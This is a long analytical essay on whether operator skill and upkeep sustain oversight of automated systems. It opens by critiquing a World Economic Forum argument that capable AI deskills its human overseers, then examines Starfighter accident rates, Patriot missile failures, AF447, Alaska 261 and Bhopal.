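The GPQA figures appear in the World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox*, which argues that more capable AI weakens human oversight. In this account, organisations give a better system more work, so its overseers get less practice, lose the skill they need to judge it, and catch fewer of its mistakes. The argument extends Bainbridge's to office work. Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the steps is very uneven.

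The improvement in AI is well measured. Besides GPQA, the article cites SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. The best system solved under 5% of them in 2023, and leading systems now solve well over 90% on a later, checked version of the test. Neither benchmark measures what happens to the people who supervise these systems.

The article claims that people who hand work to AI also lose the practice that work gave them. It relies on Anthropic's Economic Index, which finds AI use concentrated in mid-to-high-wage knowledge work such as software development, where skill matters. But a software developer who uses AI every day might write less code, or might write the same amount and produce more overall. The article acknowledges that Anthropic declines to predict widespread deskilling.

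The link between less practice and less skill has the most research behind it, but most of that research concerns people who stopped practising altogether. Among people who keep working beside an automated aid, Casner and colleagues found that some skills survived and others apparently did not, and the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. The claim that skill fades steadily is therefore a guess. How fast a skill fades depends on the task and on how much practice remains.

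None of these studies measured whether losing skill made people worse at catching an AI system's errors. The article cites experiments in which professional pilots made errors in about 55% of cases where the information they needed was available to check. That is evidence of automation bias, which can affect people whose skills are current. The article's example of skill loss, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, is an illustration rather than a case anyone studied.

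Researchers could test the argument by giving two similar groups of overseers AI systems of different quality for a year. Every few months, each person would do some of the work unaided and review output containing planted errors. If the article is right, the group with the better system would lose more unaided skill, and the people who lost the most skill would miss the most planted errors. Even then, the better system could let through less harm, unless the share of errors missed rose faster than the number of errors fell.

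The article ends with a test for employers, which is whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. This is the right test where a person has to take over when the system fails, but it is less useful for error detection. Skitka's students could read the gauges and still missed failures because they didn't look. Someone who could never have written a complex program may also notice that it charges customers twice.

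### What practice can restore

The World Economic Forum article, van de Sande and colleagues, and Levartovsky and Kopylov all recommend regular work without the AI aid. None of them cites a trial showing that this preserved the skill of people who oversee AI, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it would. Its doctors worked without the aid for nearly half of their examinations, far more than most employers would accept as practice, and their detection rate still fell. If the aid caused that fall, this much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

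One possible reason is that the work gave them no feedback, since a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier research that linked skill loss to absent or inadequate feedback. A hospital could record unaided examinations, run the AI aid on the recordings afterwards and show doctors what they had missed. This would cost little to try, but it would not reveal growths that the aid also misses.

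The 2025 meta-analysis gives a rough idea of how often people need refresher training in skills with a physical component. If accuracy declines by 0.08 standard deviations a month and each session fully restores it, someone who trains every three months loses about 0.24 standard deviations between sessions, or roughly a quarter of the original gain. Someone who trains once a year loses 0.96, nearly all of it. These figures are averages for people who don't use the skill between sessions. The assumption of full recovery is also generous, since Tatel cites research on military tasks, such as operating a tank gunner's position, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore what people had lost.

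Skills may last longer when training is more realistic. In 2011, Boet and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session on a high-fidelity simulator. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.94 standard deviations when the later test took place in conditions similar to the training, and 2.07 when the conditions differed. The second figure is based on only four results, but it makes sense that the loss would be greater in different conditions. An overseer who will have to stop an AI agent while busy with other work should practise on the real controls in the same conditions.

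Simulators also let trainers show people failures that they would rarely meet at work. Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said their airlines at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings. These seven handled the three failures no better than the rest, but the group was too small to show that such practice is useless. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not unfamiliar ones. The training that led Skitka's students to follow fewer wrong instructions may have helped because it covered the errors people make with any automated aid rather than particular faults.

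## Accident and availability records of the same equipment under different operators

Fleet records include crashes and breakdowns that researchers could never stage in an experiment. When several air forces fly the same aircraft, its design is roughly constant, so differences in their accident rates can reflect how they operate and maintain it, but also differences in missions, weather and modifications to the aircraft.

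The most famous example is the Lockheed F-104 Starfighter, a single-engine fighter that could fly at twice the speed of sound. The US Air Force introduced it in 1958, and fifteen allied air forces later flew it, the last until 2004.

### The usual explanation for West Germany's losses

West Germany acquired 916 Starfighters and lost 292 of them in accidents, which killed 116 pilots. In the usual account, the accidents were mostly due to the people flying and maintaining the aircraft. The US Air Force wanted Starfighter pilots to have at least 1,500 flying hours, while West German pilots had about 400. Poorly trained conscripts helped maintain the aircraft.

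Official records support the account of the ground crews. Draeger's report to the West German parliament, *Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses (5. Ausschuß) über die Beratungen zum Waffensystem „Starfighter"* (1966), covers 25 hours of defence committee meetings. Conscripts could not work on the aircraft independently, so they only fetched and carried, and the trained mechanics lost time supervising them. Electronics technicians were especially scarce. Spare parts often arrived late because manufacturers and squadrons drew on the same depots. Each airfield had indoor space for 15 to 20 aircraft but needed space for 42, and some safety modifications took up to three years to reach the fleet.

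There is less evidence about the pilots. The comparison of 400 hours with 1,500 seems to come from the memoirs of Eric Brown, a British test pilot. A paper of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, gives the flying hours of one pilot, Lieutenant Arndt, whose Starfighter crashed in July 1966. He had flown 590 hours in total and 178 on the F-104G, the main German version, but less than 12 in the month before the crash. His total is far below 1,500, although one pilot's hours can't establish an average.

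### Losses per flying hour

People usually compare air forces by the share of their Starfighters that crashed. Canada lost 46%, Belgium 41%, Italy 38%, West Germany 32%, Denmark 24% and Norway 14%, while Spain lost none. Figures for Japan range from three aircraft to 15% of the fleet. West Germany is nowhere near the top of this list, but the list is misleading anyway, because an aircraft that flies three times as much has three times as many chances to crash. Losses per flying hour are a fairer measure:

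| Air force | Aircraft lost | Flying hours | Losses per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | – | 25.2 |
| West Germany | 292 of 916 | 1,975,646 | 14.8 |
| Italy (to 1997) | 137 of 360 | 928,000 | 14.8 |
| Canada | 110 of 238 | about 0.8 to 1.4 million | about 8 to 14 |
| Norway | 6 of 43 | 56,000 | 10.7 |
| Spain | 0 of 21 | 17,500 | 0 |

The German hours come from Peitzmeier's *The fate of the German Starfighter*, a page on an enthusiasts' website. Peitzmeier also gives a rate of one loss per 6,630 hours, but his totals work out to one per 6,766, a difference too small to matter here.

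Canada's total flying hours have to be estimated. Its Starfighters had flown about 6,000 hours each when they retired, roughly three times the German average. If all 238 had flown that long, Canada would have lost 7.7 aircraft per 100,000 hours. The true rate must be higher, because the 110 aircraft that crashed stopped flying early. But even if those 110 had never flown, the other 128 would have flown 768,000 hours, for a rate of 14.3. This range is rough, because Canada gave some aircraft to Denmark and Norway before they had flown 6,000 hours. Canada lost a larger share of its Starfighters than any other air force, but its accident rate per flying hour was probably lower than West Germany's.

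The American figure is the hardest to reconcile with the usual explanation, because the US Air Force demanded 1,500 hours of experience yet lost its Starfighters at a much higher rate than the German air force, which supposedly accepted 400. *An HFACS Analysis of German F-104 Starfighter Accidents* (Esser and Ruff-Stahl, 2020) cites an even higher American rate of 30.63 accidents per 100,000 hours.

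Spain and Norway flew so little that chance could explain much of the difference between their loss rates and West Germany's. Their records still seem to support the usual explanation better, since Historic Wings (2012), an aviation history site, credits both with excellent training and highly experienced staff. Spain had no losses in 17,500 hours. At West Germany's rate, it would have expected 2.6 and had about a 7.5% chance of none. Spain's record is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 17 losses per 100,000 hours, which would be worse than West Germany's. People single out Spain because it had the best result of all the users, and the best result in a group usually owes something to luck.

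Norway's six losses are even less remarkable. At West Germany's rate, about eight losses would be expected in the same number of hours, and the chance of six or fewer would be 28%.

### Missions, weather and engines

Spain used its Starfighters only as interceptors, the role Lockheed had designed them for, and mostly in good weather. West Germany mainly used them as fighter-bombers, flying fast and low over hilly country in poor visibility. According to the Deutsches Museum's *Cold war military aircraft*, these new roles required extensive changes to the equipment and structure. Canada also flew its Starfighters low over Europe, and bad weather contributed to almost half of its losses.

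Michel (2015), a US Air Force historian, writes in *F-104* that the West German version was 2,000 pounds heavier than the original but had the same engine. Pilots learned to fly it in Arizona, which has almost 300 sunny days a year, then had to make very fast landings in German weather. They were competent in the conditions they had trained for, but they had to work in different ones. Germany's total flying hours also include the Arizona flying, which *GAF wings*, a list of German units, puts at 269,750 hours, or 14% of the total, so even the national rate averages two very different climates.

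The F-104's General Electric J79 engine was another source of trouble. In US service, engine problems alone caused 9.48 accidents per 100,000 hours, according to Esser and Ruff-Stahl's figures. The F-106, another single-engine American fighter of the period, had 9.47 accidents per 100,000 hours from all causes combined. The two-engined F-4 Phantom also used the J79 but had only 0.16 engine-related accidents per 100,000 hours, presumably because it could usually fly home on one engine.

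Engine maturity could explain why the Americans had a higher accident rate than the Germans despite having more experienced pilots. The US Air Force received the first Starfighters while their J79 engine was still in development. One fault made the exhaust nozzle open by itself, and the aircraft suddenly lost most of its thrust. Lockheed's chief designer said this took nine years to fix. Later users got better engines and learned from the earlier crashes. If the Americans had flown the later version on the same missions as the Germans, their experience might have given them the lower rate.

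West Germany's problems with jets began before the F-104. It also lost 202 of its 558 F-84s, or 36%. Historic Wings concludes from the two jets' similar loss records that the air force was at fault rather than the aircraft. Esser and Ruff-Stahl reply that the F-84's losses were also unacceptable, and that American records show the F-104 to have been more dangerous than other fighters of its time. These positions are compatible, since West Germany could have been an inexperienced operator that bought an unforgiving aircraft.

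### West Germany before and after 1966

Comparing West Germany's record across different years avoids some of these problems, since the country, the missions and the climate stayed much the same. General Johannes Steinhoff took command of the air force in August or September 1966, after a long series of crashes. He is often credited with ending the crisis by grounding the Starfighters until they were safer.

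The official accident rates in Draeger's report cover the years before he arrived:

| Year | Starfighters destroyed | Accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 2 | 86.2 |
| 1962 | 7 | 133.8 |
| 1963 | 0 | 10.6 |
| 1964 | 9 | 55.9 |
| 1965 | 26 | 87.7 |

The early accident rates are based on very little flying. In 1961 there were two accidents in 2,300 hours, and four of the aircraft lost in 1962 crashed together in formation flight. The rise in 1964 and 1965 is more informative, because nearly all the squadrons were then converting to new aircraft, and Starfighter hours grew by 175% in 1964 and another 58% in 1965.

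The rate for all accidents began to fall before Steinhoff took over. *Flugsicherheit in der Bundeswehr* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1966), a written answer by the defence minister from July of that year, gives a rate of 44.1 per 100,000 hours for January to May 1966, down from 78.1 in the same months of 1965. This figure includes light accidents as well as crashes, and crashes were not becoming rarer. Esser and Ruff-Stahl count 46 crashes between February 1965 and July 1966. Draeger lists 26 for the whole of 1965, so about 20 must have happened in the first seven months of 1966, a faster pace than the year before.

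The crash rate fell by about half afterwards. Michel counts 61 crashes by the middle of 1966, and the hundredth came in December 1968. That makes about 39 in two and a half years, or 1.3 a month, compared with 2.6 a month during the crisis. If the fleet was flying more, as Steinhoff wanted, the risk per flying hour fell further.

Time's *West Germany*, an article about the hundredth crash, made the more dramatic claim that the rate fell from 83.6 crashes per 100,000 hours in 1965 to 10.8. The first figure may include accidents of every kind, since it is close to the official figure of 87.7, which does. If the second counts only destroyed aircraft, the comparison greatly exaggerates the improvement.

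It is also hard to say how much the grounding itself contributed. The air force had already restricted low flying, night flying and flights over the sea at various points in 1966. The Press' *Starfighters Grounded* (1966) reported new restrictions on 8 December, after another accident whose cause was still unknown. By then many other changes were under way:

- Pilots spent 1,175 hours in Starfighter simulators in the first three months of 1966, compared with 1,804 in the whole of 1965.
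- The air force sold 165 surplus aircraft, which freed staff for the Starfighter squadrons, and brought in technicians from industry.
- Squadrons finished fitting an emergency system to close the exhaust nozzle, and continued to modify the nose wheel.
- Technicians and pilots were due to receive extra pay.

Time adds that Steinhoff introduced more than 2,000 design and safety changes, sent some maintenance to private companies and told his pilots to "fly, fly, fly". Their average flying time rose from under 200 hours to between 500 and 1,000. Lockheed Martin's *F-104 Starfighter* credits training that the company paid for, though Lockheed had an obvious interest in blaming inexperience rather than its product. Since the pilots, mechanics and aircraft all improved at about the same time, the yearly figures can't show how much each mattered.

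Some improvement would probably have happened without any of these measures. When West Germany introduced the F-84F, the aircraft's accident rate fell from 160.6 per 100,000 hours in 1958 to 59.9 in 1960, rose to 75.2 in 1961, and then stayed between about 20 and 50. Draeger's committee heard that other countries saw the same pattern with new aircraft. The timing of the Starfighter reforms also exaggerates their effect, because governments tend to act after an unusually bad period, and a better one is likely to follow anyway.

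### What investigators blamed

Investigators attributed 6 of the 26 Starfighter losses in 1965 mainly to pilot error, 8 to technical faults, and 7 to other factors, such as weather and airfield equipment. The remaining 5 were unexplained or still under investigation. If poor flying skill were the main problem, pilot error should have been the dominant cause. Hardly any specific cause occurred more than once, which led Draeger to conclude that there was no typical Starfighter accident.

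These categories are not clear-cut. *GAF crashes*, a list on the same website as Peitzmeier's page, includes the crash of a pilot who could not land at either of two airfields in a snowstorm in December 1965 and ejected when he ran out of fuel. An investigator could attribute the crash to the weather, the pilot's planning, the airfields or training in Arizona.

Esser and Ruff-Stahl had access to the original files on 71 later accidents, from 1978 to 1986. They could establish a cause for 69, and in 35 of those the pilot had done nothing wrong. Of these 35, the engine failed for technical reasons in 17 and after bird strikes in 11, and the other 7 involved different technical faults. By then, the air force had flown the Starfighter for almost two decades, so inexperience with a new aircraft explained little.

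But a "technical" failure, such as an engine failure, can happen because the manufacturer designed the part badly or because a mechanic missed a crack. Esser and Ruff-Stahl looked for unsafe acts by pilots and left out the management of the air force, so their figures don't separate these causes. The figures do show that better pilots could have prevented at most about half of the accidents, unless they could also have saved aircraft that the actual pilots could not.

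The files also record how many hours the pilots had flown in the Starfighter. Among pilots with up to 500 hours, 9 of 12 errors were failures of basic flying skill, such as letting the aircraft stall. Among those with more than 1,000 hours, 6 of 14 were. This fits the idea that handling skill improves with practice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't show which group was safer, because that depends on how many hours each group flew without an accident.

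### Hospital equipment that nobody repairs

Equipment breaks down much more often than it kills someone, so availability records provide more data than accident records. Perry and Malkin (2011), in *Effectiveness of medical equipment donations to improve health systems*, found earlier estimates that as much as 96% of hospital equipment in poorer countries was out of service, with little evidence behind them. They collected inventories covering 112,040 pieces of equipment in 16 countries and found that 38.3% were out of service, with national figures ranging from under 1% to 47%. The main reasons were a lack of training, poor equipment management and inadequate infrastructure, such as unreliable electricity.

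Much of the broken medical equipment in poorly resourced hospitals can be repaired without the expensive foreign parts that people often assume it needs. In *Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment in resource-poor settings*, Malkin and Keane (2010) report that engineers and engineering students tried to repair 2,529 broken items in 60 hospitals, using only materials they could find locally. They returned 1,821 (72%) to service. A quarter of the documented repairs involved installing the equipment properly or teaching staff to use it. Most of the others needed fairly basic work on things like plumbing, power supplies and mechanical parts. Malkin and Keane estimated that an assistant with 107 simple skills could have fixed 66% of the broken equipment.

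If the same proportion of repairs were possible in the hospitals Perry and Malkin studied, the share of equipment out of service would fall from 38.3% to about 11%. This estimate is optimistic. The two studies looked at different hospitals, and staff may have asked for help mainly with equipment they thought worth saving. A repaired machine may also fail a month later if nobody learns to maintain it.

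This is stronger evidence about competence than the Starfighter comparisons, because the engineers added basic technical knowledge while the machines, the hospitals and the supply of imported parts stayed the same. Most of the equipment then worked again. The results still concern availability more than safety. A patient can die because a ventilator is broken, or because a student has repaired it and it now delivers too little air.

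### Aircraft that depend on outside maintenance

Money and trained staff do not guarantee good upkeep. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) that only about 55% of US F-35 fighters could fly at least one of their missions in March 2023. The military's goals were 85% to 90%, depending on the version. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, partly because the military was years late setting up its own workshops. GAO also found that the military relied heavily on contractors and lacked some of the technical data it needed to do the work itself.

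These delays count as waiting time in the availability formula, and more skilful mechanics on the flight line can do little to shorten them. Low availability can still make flying less safe if pilots practise less because too few aircraft are fit to fly.

The Afghan Air Force depended even more on outside help. American-funded contractors did much of the maintenance on the Black Hawk helicopters and other aircraft that the United States had supplied. In early 2021, US advisers judged that without the contractors, none of its aircraft types could stay effective in combat for more than a few months. The contractors then left along with US forces. According to a July 2021 report to Congress by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, the share of Black Hawks ready to fly fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June. For the AC-208, a light attack aircraft, it fell from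 93% to 63%.

These figures compare the same air force over a few weeks, too short a time for the aircraft's design or the pilots' skill to change much. But the contractors left while the Taliban were advancing, and the Afghan Air Force was flying much more to support troops on the ground. Every type of aircraft it flew was exceeding its recommended maintenance interval by at least 25%. Heavier use would have reduced readiness even if the contractors had stayed, although it would also have increased the need for them. The record ends in August 2021, when the Afghan government collapsed, so it can't show how many aircraft would have crashed if crews had kept flying them without proper maintenance.

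### Why operator skill is hard to isolate

Maintenance and skill affect each other, so their effects would be hard to separate even with perfect records. Draeger's committee heard that the school for Starfighter pilots had not completed all its planned flying in 1965, mainly because of staff shortages and the high proportion of conscripts, and partly because of noise limits. The defence ministry reasoned that pilots became safer with experience, so ground crews had to "produce" as many flying hours as possible. A shortage of mechanics could therefore cause a crash years later by leaving a pilot with too little flying experience, and investigators would record that crash as pilot error.

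The closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Starfighter records is between two West German wings. The committee found that Wing 33, which had fully converted to the F-104, had much better readiness and safety than Wing 34, which was still converting and also flew F-84s. Both wings belonged to the same air force, flew the F-104 and had similar weather. But conversion affected mechanics, spare parts and pilots at once, and two wings are too few to rule out other differences, such as a better commander.

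Serious accidents are also too rare for most comparisons to be reliable. Suppose one air force loses 15 aircraft per 100,000 hours, and another loses half as many solely because its crews are better trained. Each would need to fly about 300,000 hours, roughly 18 times as much as Spain flew its Starfighters, for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Only the largest users flew that much, and their engines, missions and crews all changed over the years it took.

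Air forces could learn more by recording the circumstances of ordinary flights as well as crashes. For every hour flown, they would need the pilot's total and recent experience, the mission, the weather and any overdue maintenance. Analysts could then compare experienced and inexperienced pilots in the same wing on the same kind of flight. They would also have to allow for commanders giving the hardest missions to their best pilots, which can make skilled pilots look more dangerous than they are. Counting smaller events, such as unstable landings or missed warnings, would supply far more data than counting crashes, but the data would help only if those events predict crashes. West German investigators had little chance to do this. They asked for flight data recorders in 1961, but the first Starfighter did not get one until 1974, and only 50 ever had them.

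## Accident investigations of failed operation and failed upkeep

Fleet statistics can show that one operator crashed more often than another, but not how a missed inspection or a badly trained crew led to a particular crash. Investigators can often work that out from recordings, wreckage, maintenance logs and interviews. The US Army's Patriot air defence system is an especially useful case because it has failed through both poor upkeep and poor operation. In 1991 faulty upkeep left a barracks undefended, and in 2003 Patriot crews who trusted their computers too much shot down two friendly aircraft.

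### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

When a Patriot radar picks up a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile should be at the next radar pulse. It then searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate, and treats any object it finds there as a Scud.

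The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment someone switched it on. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so its value for 0.1 was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰). The error in the time therefore grew the longer the computer ran. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it was:

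360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, the last distance would be about 575 metres. Either distance is far too large for the system to track a Scud, because it loses the missile once the gate has shifted by half, after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

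This clock error should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them. For pulses one second apart, the computer would be wrong by a millionth of a second. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* how an incomplete software update made the error dangerous. Programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot deal with fast missiles, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole third of a second in the result.

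### A vague warning and a late update

Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army kept Patriot batteries in fixed positions and ran them for days.

On 11 February, the Army office responsible for Patriot received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, the office could have calculated that the system would fail after about 20 hours, but it didn't because it assumed that other users ran their systems for shorter periods. It corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't say how long was too long. A crew could have removed the error by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

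The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) give a slightly different account, in which the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but nobody installed it in the battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates could be right if the software took two days to reach Dhahran. The newspaper also reports that the Army sent crews no alert at all, which is harder to reconcile with GAO's account. The practical result was much the same, since even the warning GAO describes did not tell crews when to restart.

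The Army also had less data than it could have. US commanders chose not to attach external recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used the recorders and supplied the data that exposed the fault.

GAO attributed the failure to the software, and its timeline suggests that the organisation maintaining the software was at fault. Neither account blames the crew. The system was designed with a clock whose error grew until someone restarted the computer, so its safety depended on users following a limit that nobody had given them. A restart might not have saved the soldiers, however. Army investigators could identify only the most likely reason the battery did not fire, and Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds even when tracking them.

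### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The operators had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire.

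Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the IFF's power supply had probably failed, although the IFF appeared to the crew to be working. British investigators also named Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules for opening fire and the operators' training as factors.

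After this accident, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference created a false missile track on the screens. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

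US Patriots engaged 11 targets in that campaign, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly. Defense Science Board (2005), the report of a panel that advises the Pentagon, counts about 41,000 coalition flights in the same period, so Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Mistakes this rare still made up nearly a fifth of the engagements because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. An operator who had watched the system ignore thousands of friendly aircraft therefore had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it was about to fire.

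### How operators became supervisors

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory gave the question to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft make the airspace more crowded and targets harder to identify. When the Army first deployed Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement, and after Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode.

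As a result, operators who had once made most of the decisions now had to supervise a computer and stop it when it was wrong. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, argues that the designers left operators whatever the computer could not handle, as Bainbridge had warned. Nobody worked out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army's human-factors reviewers missed the change for two decades because they kept assessing controls and displays as if crews still worked the system by hand.

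Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this was not included in the crews' training. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust "the system without question". Their training consisted largely of fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. After 1991 the Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

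Hawley blamed decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier more than the crews, who had done what the Army taught them to do. In his view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. But he wrote that warning eleven years before the accidents, which makes it better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards. He concedes that specialists like him can predict what kinds of errors will happen much better than when or how often. The Defense Science Board agreed that operators needed more control and that they had learned to trust the software. It also emphasised the poor performance of IFF and the weak links between air defence units, which crew training would not have fixed.

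### What the Army changed

Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the system so that people really made the firing decisions, and that it require more expertise of crews.

The Army made more progress on the equipment. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly agree to each engagement. This removed the need for the standby arrangement that had failed in 2003. The Army also added oversight to the chain of command between detecting a target and firing at it.

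Training changed much less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School demonstrated a course in which expert instructors took crews through deliberate practice instead of fixed drills. The course worked well by the team's own criteria. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Operators need several years to become competent, and the personnel system usually moved them to other jobs before then.

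Part of the reason was how the Army handled test results. If a test exposed faulty equipment, the manager responsible had to produce a plan to fix it before the Army released the system, but if it exposed poor training, the evaluators could inform the training commands but had no authority to demand a plan. As a result, crews had not reached the required standard before the trial of the software intended to correct the 2003 problems, and simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft were still too frequent.

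By 2017, instructors were using scenarios based on the 2003 accidents and teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But according to Hawley, training was not much longer, and crews still made similar errors when a test departed from its script.

More human control can also leave people undefended. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to request permission. No more ballistic missiles came during that campaign, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have done.

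### A crew without its automation

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed probes iced up. The speed readings disagreed, so the flight computers disconnected the autopilot and withdrew the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. The readings recovered within about a minute. By then the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. It stalled and hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

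The crew of Air France Flight 447 could have kept the aircraft flying by holding a suitable nose angle and engine power. But France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed readings there. They never recognised the stall, although the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Casner and colleagues later tested other airline pilots, and most of them also flew too slowly when their airspeed readings failed.

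The Airbus design depended heavily on the crew because it handed them control when their instruments were most confusing. The crew got no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning could start again.

International rules bar accident investigators from assigning blame, but investigators do list causes. Most of the causes the BEA listed were things the crew did or failed to do. It named training, cockpit displays and weak reporting of earlier incidents as contributing factors. It also criticised the assumption that a surprised crew will first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. If the surprise is great enough, pilots may be unable to do any of these. Boeing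 made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

### Maintenance intervals stretched step by step

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The aircraft, an MD-83, had a movable surface on its tail that kept the nose at the right angle. A long screw turning through a nut held this surface in position. The threads inside the nut had worn away, and the pilots lost control.

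The NTSB found that the airline had not greased the screw and nut adequately. It also reconstructed how the interval between greasings had grown:

| Year of change | Greasing interval (flight hours) |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 350 |
| 1987 | 500 |
| 1988 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

No single change more than doubled the interval, but together they made it over seven times as long. Missing one greasing would have left the part without fresh grease for 700 hours in 1985 and about 5,100 hours by 1996. The manufacturer had also lengthened its recommended interval, so the airline's schedule would not have looked reckless at the time. These successive extensions closely resemble the gradual drift that Rasmussen described.

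Mechanics could also have found the problem during their periodic checks of how loose the nut had become. The airline had lengthened the interval between these checks too, from about 5,000 flight hours to about 9,550. At the last check, in September 1997, mechanics first measured the wear at the maximum allowed. Later measurements were lower, and the airline kept the nut in service. The next check was due in March 2000 under the airline's new limit of 30 months. Under the previous limit of 26 months, mechanics would have checked the nut in November 1999, about two months before the crash.

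The aircraft depended on this maintenance because it had no backup that could hold the tail surface if the threads failed. The nut had two separate threads, but both relied on the same grease and wore at the same time, so the second was not an independent backup. The NTSB listed the airline's inadequate greasing first among the causes, followed by the longer maintenance intervals and the FAA's approval of them, and then the lack of a fail-safe design. It did not name the pilots' actions as a cause.

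### Several safeguards out of service at once

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid. The water set off a reaction that heated the tank, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people in the city.

The plant had equipment meant to prevent or contain such a release:

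- A refrigeration unit could have kept the liquid cold and slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier.
- A scrubber could have neutralised some of the gas, but it was on standby.
- A flare tower could have burned some of the gas, but workers had disconnected it to replace a pipe.

Three safeguards that go out of service for unrelated reasons will rarely all be out at once, but at Bhopal the reasons were probably related. The plant was losing money and had stopped producing methyl isocyanate in October, so managers had less reason to keep the equipment ready, even though the chemical was still in the tank.

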